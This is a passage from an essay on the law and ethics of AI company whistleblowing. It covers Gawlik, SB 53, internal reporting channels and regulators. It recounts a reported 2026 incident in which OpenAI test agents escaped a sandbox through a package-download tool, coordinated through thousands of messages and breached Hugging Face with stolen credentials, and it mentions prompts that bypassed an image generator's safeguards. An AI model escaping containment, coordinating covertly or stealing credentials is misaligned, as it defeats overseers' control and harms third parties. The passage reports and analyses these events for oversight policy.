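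Gawlik had argued that the hospital would have noticed him pulling the files. He also disputed that the files would have cleared his superior at a glance, since both the hospital and the investigating judge had needed outside experts to reach that conclusion. The second point seems strong, because the courts that ruled against him reasoned that he would have seen his mistake "immediately", and that is easier to believe after experts have explained it. Liechtenstein law also obliges doctors to report findings that make them suspect a crime has caused a death, which was awkward for the state. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German association that supports whistleblowers, called the duty to investigate unreasonable in its *Offener Brief an die Große Kammer des EGMR* (2021). Gawlik asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, but Whistleblower-Netzwerk reports that the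 request was refused.

Two years later the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg who had given clients' tax returns to a journalist. It reversed an earlier ruling against him, by 12 votes to 5 according to the law firm De Bandt, and found that his criminal conviction had violated his rights. The judgment's language is friendlier to whistleblowers who are unsure of their information. They cannot be required to establish that it is authentic when they report it, since they are "rarely in a position to know the full picture", and those who have diligently tried to verify it keep their protection if it proves wrong. But the court cited *Gawlik* with approval, kept the duty to try to verify information, and repeated that a person who relies on mere rumour has not acted in good faith. Nobody disputed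 that Halet's documents were genuine, so these passages are guidance for later cases and did not decide his.

The EU Directive imposes no separate duty to verify information before reporting it. Under Article 6, people qualify for protection if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting. The preamble extends protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence, but not to those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours or hearsay. It also makes a person's motives for reporting irrelevant to whether they are protected.

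Gawlik might have won under the Directive's standard. Liechtenstein's Constitutional Court considered his suspicion understandable on the electronic files alone. His employer would have replied that a doctor who knows his records are incomplete has no reasonable grounds for accusing a colleague of killing people, and a court could have agreed. But the Directive's test is mainly about what he believed and why, whereas the human rights judges gave great weight to his failure to check further. The human rights convention sets a minimum that states may exceed, so an employee who reports a breach of the AI Act can rely on the Directive's more generous test.

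### The mismatch inside SB 53

California's SB 53 sets two thresholds in the same section. According to the text on FindLaw, a large frontier developer must give safety staff an internal process for anonymously disclosing information that they believe "in good faith" indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. But the ban on retaliation covers only staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" this.

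According to the Institute for Law & AI, an employee who honestly reports a weakly supported worry has used the channel as the legislature intended, but she has no claim under that section if her anonymity fails and the company punishes her. Anonymity can fail easily. If only three people could have seen a particular log, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it can narrow the source to those three.

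There may be a reason to demand more of an employee who sues than of one who fills in an internal form, since a retaliation lawsuit can cost the company far more. But employees are unlikely to notice the two standards when they open the form. It would be better to protect everyone who uses the internal channel honestly, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recommended in a 2010 resolution quoted in *Gawlik*. Employers could still discipline people who knowingly make false reports. They would lose the power to punish people for honest reports made on poor grounds, and it is hard to see why a company that wants to hear about problems would need that power.

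### The case for a low threshold

The ethical argument for protecting unverified concerns runs as follows:

1. Insiders see signs of danger before anyone outside the company does.
2. To confirm those signs, they usually need records or tests that they cannot get.
3. If the law protected only confirmed reports, many insiders would therefore wait or keep quiet.
4. The lost reports would include the most useful ones, which arrive while someone can still prevent the harm.
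5. The law should therefore protect reports that insiders have not confirmed.

The claim that insiders see danger first is the easiest to accept. The European Union uses it in the Directive's preamble to justify protecting people who report unsafe products, since staff of manufacturers and distributors are "much closer to information" about those products.

The claim about access is true of many employees but not all. AI companies divide up sensitive information, and a junior engineer may see one log out of 20. A head of security can usually see the rest, and so is in much the same position as Gawlik. The claim therefore supports a threshold that rises with the employee's access, but it doesn't justify excusing anyone from a check that would take ten minutes.

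There is less evidence that a high threshold deters people from reporting. Dehn's remark about legal advice is plausible, and the European Union says in the Directive's first recital that fear of retaliation often discourages people from reporting "concerns or suspicions". But neither shows that employees know which threshold applies to them or would act differently if it changed. A lower threshold probably helps most where a lawyer or support organisation tells the employee about it.

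Even if every premise holds, the argument only rules out requiring proof. It does not show that good faith should be enough, because an employee can have reasonable grounds for a concern without access to all the relevant information.

### False alarms and De George's objection

The main reason to ask for more than honesty is that false alarms hurt people. Gawlik took his suspicions to prosecutors who were bound by confidentiality, but the police still questioned his innocent superior, and the local press repeatedly discussed whether the man had killed patients. An AI company employee who wrongly reports that a colleague sabotaged a safety test could do similar damage. False alarms also take up time that officials might otherwise spend on better-founded reports, and they can delay a useful product. If most reports are wrong, officials may start to ignore them.

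The best-known account of how much evidence a whistleblower needs is in the philosopher Richard De George's textbook *Business Ethics*. He argues that an employee may go public if her company's product or policy threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the internal procedures. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change. De George reasons that morality does not oblige people to risk their careers on a claim nobody is likely to believe.

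De George requires documented evidence for a duty to blow the whistle, but not for permission to do so. People who cite him for a strict legal standard overlook this distinction. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with permission, since they stop employers from punishing people who choose to speak. His argument gives no reason to let an employer punish someone who speaks without enough evidence to create a duty. He was also writing about disclosure to the public, whereas the laws for AI staff mainly protect reports to managers and officials, who can check a claim before it harms anyone.

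A critic could still adapt his condition and argue that the law should encourage only reports that an impartial observer would believe. But in an AI company, the employer often holds the documents, and it decides who may read the logs and how long to keep them. A rule that protected only documented claims would let a company weaken its employees' protection by restricting their access, possibly without meaning to. The *Gawlik* test avoids part of this problem because it requires only the checks that circumstances permit.

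How sure an employee must be should also depend on what is at stake. If a concern has a 10% chance of being real, reporting it is worthwhile on average when the harm the report would prevent is more than nine times the harm a false alarm would do, because a false alarm is nine times as likely. A report that could prevent the theft of a dangerous model easily meets that test if a false alarm would only waste a few days of an official's time. A false alarm does much more harm if the report publicly accuses a named person of a crime, and the human rights judges were right to expect more care where someone's reputation is at stake.

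By this reasoning, anyone who fears human extinction could justify a report on even a tiny probability, because the harm would be so large. That would bring back the good-faith standard for the claims that are hardest to check, so the law should still require employees to have grounds for their estimate of the probability.

Reasonable belief seems the right threshold for reports to officials, provided that facts the employee could easily have looked up count in judging whether the belief was reasonable. Good faith should be enough for reports inside the company. Employees should check accusations against individuals more carefully than reports about systems.

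### What the engineer should check and record

By these tests, the engineer with the suspicious log has a reasonable belief that something went wrong with the records, but she is on weaker ground if she reports that the model escaped. Before she goes outside the company, she should do the checks that are open to her:

- Count how often similar gaps appear in the logs of ordinary test runs, since she maintains those machines.
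- Look up whether anyone scheduled maintenance or approved an outside connection at that hour, if she is allowed to see the schedule.
- Ask whoever runs the network who owns the outside computer, and ask her manager for the missing records.

She should not open files that she has no permission to read. None of the tests above requires it, and it could expose her to separate legal trouble. If her manager refuses to show her the records, the refusal helps her by showing that she tried to check her concern as far as the circumstances permitted. *Gawlik* would then be a poor precedent for her employer, because Gawlik himself could have read the decisive files at any time.

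Her notes should give the exact entries and times, the other explanations she considered, what she asked for and the answers she got. They should also state what she believed when she wrote them, including which rule or danger she had in mind, so that nobody can call her reasons an afterthought, as the tribunal did in *Kilraine*. If she believes the model still has an open connection, she should report first and check later, and say in the report which checks she has not done. The judges in *Gawlik* considered urgency but found that reading the paper files would not have taken long.

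### Can a probability estimate be a reasonable belief?

AI researchers often express concerns as probabilities, and the engineer's case shows how much an estimate can depend on one easy check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a model tries to escape in 1% of test runs of this kind. She also thinks an escape attempt would leave a connection and a gap like this half the time, while an ordinary run would do so once in 200. In 20,000 runs, she would expect 200 escape attempts, 100 of which leave this pattern, and 19,800 ordinary runs, 99 of which leave it too. The chance that she is looking at an escape attempt is therefore 100 in 199, or about 50%.

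If she counts the gaps and finds the pattern in one ordinary run in 20, the ordinary runs would produce 990 such logs, and the chance of an escape would fall to 100 in 1,090, or about 9%. A court applying *Lachance* would probably treat that figure as readily ascertainable, so it would judge her belief as if she had done the count.

Whether 9% or 50% is enough depends on what the law requires an employee to believe. Under laws that protect reports of violations, she must believe that a violation has happened or is likely. The British tribunal in *Kraus* read "likely" as more probable than not, but the Court of Appeal later overturned that decision on another point, so the weight of that reading is now debatable. The EU Directive requires breaches that have not yet occurred to be "very likely". An employee who puts the chance of a future violation at 9% would struggle to claim that she believes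 it will happen.

Laws that protect reports of danger work differently, because a danger, or a catastrophic risk under SB 53, is itself a chance of harm. An employee could be almost certain that there is a 3% chance of disaster. She would then reasonably believe that the risk exists, although she expects no disaster. The same reading fits British law, which covers information tending to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. A worker can be sure that a machine endangers its operators while thinking that it will probably injure nobody this year. No court appears to have ruled on a numerical estimate from an AI researcher. Some judges may be sceptical, especially in the United States, where *Chambers* makes the likelihood of harm part of the test for whether a danger is specific.

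A number without a basis would probably fail everywhere. "I think there is a 20% chance that this model will kill people" has no more factual content than the complaint about health and safety requirements. The claim becomes much stronger if the researcher states which test results the figure rests on, how she derived it from them, and what result would lower it, so that a colleague with the same training could follow the steps and reach a similar figure.

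Experts often disagree about AI, but that need not defeat an employee's claim. The Administrative Review Board cited a judge's view that if reasonable minds could differ on whether a belief was reasonable, a court should not settle the question without a full hearing. So a researcher whose estimate falls within the range that competent colleagues defend has a good chance of getting that hearing. One whose estimate is ten times higher than anyone else's would need to explain what she knows that her colleagues don't.

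## Reporting inside the company

Employees with a concern usually tell their employer first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did so (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least as high. The employer is also the obvious place to take an unverified concern because it holds the records that could settle the question, though it may have reasons not to look at them.

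### How a report moves through a company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) describes its internal reporting process in unusual detail. An employee who suspects misconduct can tell a manager, HR, the legal department or the Compliance team, or report anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The employee should normally get an update within 30 days.

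OpenAI has a different route for concerns about AI safety, which it defines broadly as any good-faith concern that its models or products could harm customers, third parties or society. It prefers staff to raise these in ordinary discussion first. If an employee escalates one, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board.

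OpenAI says this review is not "a formal investigation", so Compliance has to establish who decided and what they knew, but not whether the danger is real. This seriously limits the review's use for unverified concerns, because nobody has to obtain the records that the employee can't get. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the part on misconduct. For safety concerns, Compliance promises only to tell the employee when its review is over.

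### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give its safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and to send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI considers this quarterly sharing the most important feature, because it lets directors see what worries the staff and how managers have dealt with it.

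The Institute also points out weaknesses in the law, which requires a "reasonable" process without defining the term. A company could therefore put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, or an executive whom a report might accuse. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) compares OpenAI's new policy with SB 53 and lists four duties that the policy omits: the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, a yearly notice telling staff their rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee reading the policy wouldn't know it. However, OpenAI seems to open its anonymous line to all staff, which is more than SB 53 requires.

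It is hard to say which companies these duties bind. By the Institute's count on 26 January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed SB 53's computing threshold, and only OpenAI also had the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". xAI is probably a large developer now too, because SpaceX bought it in February and SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

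Anthropic, Google and Meta easily meet the revenue test, so whether the law applies to them depends on how much computing power they have used in training, which companies seldom publish. Meta has told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it is writing a protocol for reports of "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, which suggests Meta expects the law to apply to it. Illinois will require a similar channel, also with monthly updates, from January 2027.

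### What five companies promise

The table draws on OpenAI's policy, AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy, and the companies' answers to Future of Life Institute surveys. The institute's scores, out of 10, are from July 2026, with November 2025 scores in brackets.

| Company | What is public | Reports it accepts | Who handles them | Contractors covered? | Promises no retaliation? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
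| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Compliance, with experts | Yes | Yes | 5.4 (4.8) |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework; a wider policy is private | Breaches of law and of the framework, and other credible safety concerns | For the framework, the executive in charge of it, or the company's president if the report concerns that executive | Yes | Yes | 5.7 (4.7) |
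| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct | Same as Anthropic | An internal function that Google calls independent | Yes, with fewer channels | Yes | 5.6 (4.9) |
| Meta | Code of Conduct; the full policy is private | Same as Anthropic | For AI risks, under a protocol still in draft: a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | Yes | 4.7 (2.2) |
| xAI | Only a general statement | Breaches of law | Compliance or legal department | No | In general terms | 1.0 (1.0) |

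The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages 29 items, such as whether a company accepts anonymous reports and whether staff can appeal. The institute gives no points where it finds no information, so the scores partly measure how much a company discloses. Meta did not answer the institute's survey in 2025. Its score more than doubled after it did, and some of that rise may come from the answers rather than from any change in practice.

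The institute also largely accepts companies' answers without checking them, and at least one score looks wrong. It gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy says that Compliance can write back to anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line.

None of the five companies scored a point for measuring how well its internal reporting channel works or for having an outsider certify it. So nobody outside these companies knows how many safety reports they receive or how many lead to a change.

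All five companies said in the surveys that their investigators can act without management's approval, even against senior managers. But the institute rated the independence of the person who receives reports at 3 out of 10 for OpenAI, Meta and xAI, 5 for Anthropic and 8 for Google. The lower ratings seem right. When Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, reports about the safety framework went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was responsible for that framework. Meta's planned protocol would send reports about dangerous models to the executive in charge of building them.

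OpenAI promises not to retaliate against employees who report in "good faith", which it defines as having a reasonable belief. An employee with an honest but poorly grounded worry may therefore fall outside the promise, just as she may fall outside SB 53's ban on retaliation. But OpenAI expressly describes reports as bad faith only when the employee knows they are false or misleading, so it is unclear whether its policy protects honest mistakes made on weak grounds. In practice, employees still depend on the statutes for protection. AIWI warns that a company's promise usually gives American employees no right they can enforce, because most US technology companies keep the power to dismiss staff at will.

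There is less evidence about what staff think of these channels. AIWI claims on its campaign page to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study which found that AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. That is plausible, but people who stay silent in a meeting might still use an anonymous form. If a company surveyed its own staff and published the results, that would be better evidence than either source.

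### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The best test of internal reporting so far comes from OpenAI. Months before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from 29 September, gives no exact date for the emails, but "months before" suggests the spring of 2026 or earlier. According to messages the Times saw, the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. They also say staff had raised similar concerns for months, and the company dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly.

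OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sealed test environment to contain the models. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed.

The agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, got out through a tool for downloading software packages. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes how they also used the tool as a message board, so heavily that it crashed. Security staff investigated and locked it down, but did not grasp the scale of what was happening. Some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.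 They used stolen credentials to download its private code, and did much of the work within 13 hours.

OpenAI conceded in its 26 August report that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. When the Times reported the emails a month later, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster", had slowed some development and was strengthening security in testing. As reported, his reply neither confirms nor denies the exchange with the executives. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that House Democrats complain OpenAI also left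 the warnings out of a 31 August letter to one of their members.

The warning and the reply are fairly well documented, because reporters saw the messages. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that does not make the messages less genuine. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word.

It is harder to know whether acting on the warning would have prevented the breach. In late October OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. That supports the employees' view that monitoring was the weak point. But OpenAI presumably designed the new system knowing what to look for, and might not have built anything as good in the spring.

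Hindsight also affects how the warning looks. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, wants the company's management replaced. The public knows about these emails because the danger turned out to be real, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar warnings came to nothing. An executive who receives dozens of them can't stop work for each one. The reported reply is still hard to defend, because the executives cited the release schedule, which had no bearing on whether the employees were right, instead of arguing that the monitoring was good enough.

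It is also unclear whether the emails reached anyone independent of the executives. Under the January policy, OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on through the proper routes. But SB 53's quarterly reports to directors cover what staff submit through the anonymous process, so an email to an executive may never appear in them. If the two employees had also used the Integrity Line, the law would have required OpenAI to send them monthly updates and report their warning to its directors within about three months.

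### Should staff report internally first?

A manager can stop a test the same afternoon an employee reports a concern, while an official may need weeks to understand it. Insiders also know the systems, and most regulators have nobody who could read the engineer's log and say what it means, so OpenAI fairly calls the weighing of safety concerns "a high context endeavor". A report that a company has left a server unguarded could also help thieves if it leaked, so it is better if few people see it before the company fixes the problem.

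The people who judge an internal report often gain by dismissing it. An executive who accepts a warning about monitoring may have to delay a product, and that loss is immediate and certain. The breach had been only a possibility, and much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the same danger in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. The company attributes the dismissals to the researchers' handling of sensitive information.

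Companies have some interest in heeding internal warnings, because a disaster hurts them too. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Internal warnings can therefore stop a launch, even at a company that had apparently ignored them a few months earlier. But OpenAI had already suffered a public breach by then, and it would be unwise to rely on internal reporting that works well only after an accident.

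Internal reporting probably works best when the fix is easy, such as restoring a missing log, and worst when it would delay a release. Even easy fixes can meet resistance. In July the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI that it could break into the company's systems. OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

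Reporting internally can also be dangerous for the employee. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. If 75% of all whistleblowers do so, their risk of retaliation would be about six times that of people who go straight to the regulator (95/75 divided by 5/25). That estimate is almost certainly too high, because the two percentages describe different groups, and people whose employer punishes them for an internal report have an extra reason to go to the SEC and so enter its figures. It is still plausible that internal reporting carries more risk, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act for the company.

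In securities cases, the US Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people who report only to their employer. But SB 53 protects internal reports and lets employees choose whether to report to their employer or to the authorities. OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without telling the company.

Reporting internally first is a sensible default when the company can fix the problem quickly and the person receiving the report did not make the decision that raised the concern. The employee should put the concern in writing and decide in advance how long to wait. She has good reason to report outside the company if its answer addresses the schedule but not the danger. The case for reporting internally first is weak if the people who would judge the report are also its subject, or if she expects them to destroy records.

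The engineer with the suspicious log has already told her manager. If she works for a large developer in California, her next step should be the formal channel, because the company must tell its directors about reports made there. Reporting anonymously will not help her much, because her manager already knows she is worried about the log.

In her report she should ask the company to preserve the missing records. If her company's policy resembles OpenAI's and she has grounds to think somebody switched the logging off against the rules, she should say so, because possible misconduct would call for an investigator who gathers documents. She can reasonably wait until the first monthly update to decide whether to go further, unless she learns that the connection is still open.

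## Reporting to regulators and law enforcement

An employee who gets no useful answer from her company can take the concern to a public authority. Officials have less reason than managers to dismiss it, but they can use only the powers a legislature has given them. Most of those powers concern breaches of the law. The table compares the main authorities. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

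| Authority | How to report | Anonymous? | What it can do | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Telephone hotline | The law doesn't say; identity confidential during the first review | Sue over breaches of SB 53 | No reply required |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Online portal | Confidential; anonymity not mentioned | Review incidents and pass them on | No reply required |
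| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Online form or post | Yes, but only through a lawyer if the person wants an award | Demand records; sue over misled investors | A submission number, and possibly questions |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Online form or letter | Yes | Demand records; act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually nothing about the outcome |
| CAISSI | No public route for staff | – | Test models that companies volunteer | – |
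| EU AI Office | Online tool | Yes | Demand records, evaluate models, impose fines | Progress updates, with no stated deadline |
| National authorities in the EU | Varies by country | Each country decides | Varies by country | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback in 3 months |
| UK prescribed persons | Varies by body | Usually | Varies by body | No reply required |

### California

Under SB 53, companies' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and employees' warnings go to the Attorney General. An employee could easily report to the wrong office. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal. According to the statute on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved a model in internal use,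 and why it qualifies as critical.

But the Office of Emergency Services is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. As FindLaw reproduces it, the list consists of the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. If a safety employee uses the portal to warn of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't appear to cover her. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, covers reports to any government agency, but only reports of violations. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

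The Attorney General's hotline is safer for her. *Labor Code section 1102.7* (Public.Law) requires the Attorney General to refer each call to the appropriate authority, and officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 lets safety staff use the hotline to report catastrophic risks as well as violations. Referral works well for pollution complaints, which already have a regulator, but it is hard to say which authority should receive a report about a dangerous but lawful AI model. The Attorney General will probably keep most AI reports, since nobody else can enforce SB 53. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

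Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. California's seems much more likely, because the same section refers to the state hotline. The ambiguity matters little, because the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority.

The law exempts employees' reports from public records requests (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The Attorney General may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also publish anonymised totals every year (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The totals will cover only reports that the office has reviewed, so they may not reveal a backlog.

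The Institute for Law & AI suggested a dedicated state hotline or office for AI disclosures in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It argued that companies would benefit too, because its trained staff would be less likely to leak trade secrets. SB 53 instead added AI to a general hotline, which was cheaper, but the staff who answer calls may not know basic AI terms such as "model weights".

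### The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission

The SEC has the most developed whistleblower programme of any American agency that AI company staff are likely to use. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the tipster can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The agency's lawyers can compel a company to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath, so they can investigate concerns that an employee could not verify.

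The SEC's mandate is to protect investors, and it has no general power over dangerous technology. An executive who tells investors that the company's test environments are secure, despite having staff reports that they are not, may have committed securities fraud, even if the company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. If the executive runs the same risky tests but tells investors the truth, they have probably broken no securities law. Staff who take a safety concern to the SEC must therefore tie it to a false statement to investors or a breach of another SEC rule. In 2024, for example, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements broke the SEC's rule against obstructing reports to it.

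Tipsters are unlikely to hear much back. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Its investigations are confidential, and staff rarely tell a tipster what became of a report.

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This is the closest thing in federal law to a general power over dangerous practices, because the injury need only be likely and no other law has to forbid the practice. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to use this power against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak computer security had let hackers steal customers' card details.

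It is doubtful how far that power extends to an unreleased model, because its first victims might be another company or the general public rather than the developer's customers. Unlike the SEC, the FTC has no reward programme for tips. Reports made through its online form go into a database that police and other agencies can search, but the FTC does not resolve individual reports.

### Shane Jones's letter to the FTC

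In March 2024 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to FTC chair Lina Khan about the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones had tested it in his own time and found that harmless prompts could produce violent or sexualised pictures. CNBC, which broke the story on 6 March, reported that the term "pro-choice" alone produced images of demons and monsters.

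Jones had first reported his concerns to Microsoft, in December 2023. The company acknowledged them and referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress. He told Khan that he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. He said the company had also refused to add warnings or change the app's rating in Google's store from "E for Everyone". The rating was a good point to raise with this agency, since it amounts to a claim to parents that the app is suitable for children.

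Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and encouraged staff to use its internal channels, which Jones had already used. OpenAI had said in January that an earlier technique he reported did not bypass its safety systems. Two days after the story appeared, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones cited, including "pro choice", but that "car accident" still produced violent images. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to say more, and it appears to have announced no action since.

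The partial fix came three months after the first internal report but within days of the publicity, so publicity seems a much more likely cause than the letter to the regulator. Jones's concern was also unusually easy to confirm, because anyone could type the same prompts into the public product and see the result, as CNBC's reporters did. Staff worried about an unreleased model can't offer an official such an easy check, so they need the official's power to demand records far more than Jones did.

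### The federal AI bodies of 2026

None of the federal AI bodies that the Trump administration created or reshaped in 2026 appears to offer staff a way to report. The most prominent is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton has said reporting might become mandatory for developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

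A system that relies on companies to report their own failures needs a check on what they leave out, and insiders are the obvious one. The Force could add a way for staff to report before its deadline in February 2027. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority, so it would still have little power to act on what it learned. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, plans to rely on existing laws enforced by the Justice Department, the FTC and the SEC. Legal experts quoted in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* doubt that product liability and anti-hacking laws will fit.

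The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, mainly to coordinate AI cases and protect American AI from misuse, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An employee who suspects a crime, such as the theft of model weights, can still give the FBI a tip, anonymously if she prefers. But ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that prosecutors should notify the task force of AI investigations when it asks, and that the task force is the department's main contact with the White House body. A case that starts with a tip about a major AI company may therefore come to the White House's attention.

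CAISSI has some of the technical staff that other agencies lack, but it is not a regulator. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report to it informally. An employee could still write to CAISSI, and SB 53 would probably protect a covered employee who did, because the law covers disclosures to "a federal authority" without specifying which. However, the report might reach someone who understands it but can't act on it.

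### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models, has the only reporting tool on the list built specifically for AI insiders. It opened at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can submit documents anonymously in any EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous.

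The inbox is especially useful for unverified concerns because officials can ask follow-up questions through it. If an insider reports a gap in a log, they can ask which machine it was and who else has the records, whereas with an anonymous letter they could only guess at the missing details. The AI Office also runs a complaints tool, which is open to people with no connection to the company. Complainants must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page, so an insider who uses this tool instead of the inbox loses her anonymity.

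The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities handle most other AI systems, and the Whistleblower Directive sets deadlines for them. The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the reporter asks it not to or the acknowledgement could reveal her identity. Within three months, or six in justified cases, it must tell her what it has done or plans to do, and why. If the report belongs with a different authority, the authority that received it must forward it securely and tell her. No American authority in the table has any comparable duty.

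These deadlines bind the member states, not the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. On its page, the AI Office commits to confidentiality and updates but gives no dates. An employee reporting concerns about the most powerful models, which only the AI Office supervises, therefore gets a better reporting tool but less assurance of when they will hear back.

The UK government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, and the subjects on which each can receive disclosures. The Information Commissioner, for example, takes reports about personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive about dangers at work. The UK has no general AI regulator, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list. An employee who tells the Institute about a dangerous model may therefore have to meet the much stricter conditions that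 apply to wider disclosures. Prescribed persons must publish yearly figures on the disclosures they receive, but the law does not require them to investigate or reply.

### Warnings that nobody can act on

The central weakness of the American system is that an employee can make a fully protected report to an official who has no power to act on it, a problem the Institute for Law & AI noted in SB 53. Suppose a safety researcher tells California's Attorney General that a model will probably help amateurs build a biological weapon, and the developer has followed its published framework and described the risk honestly. SB 53 protects the researcher, but the developer has broken no law that the Attorney General could enforce, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to stop the release.

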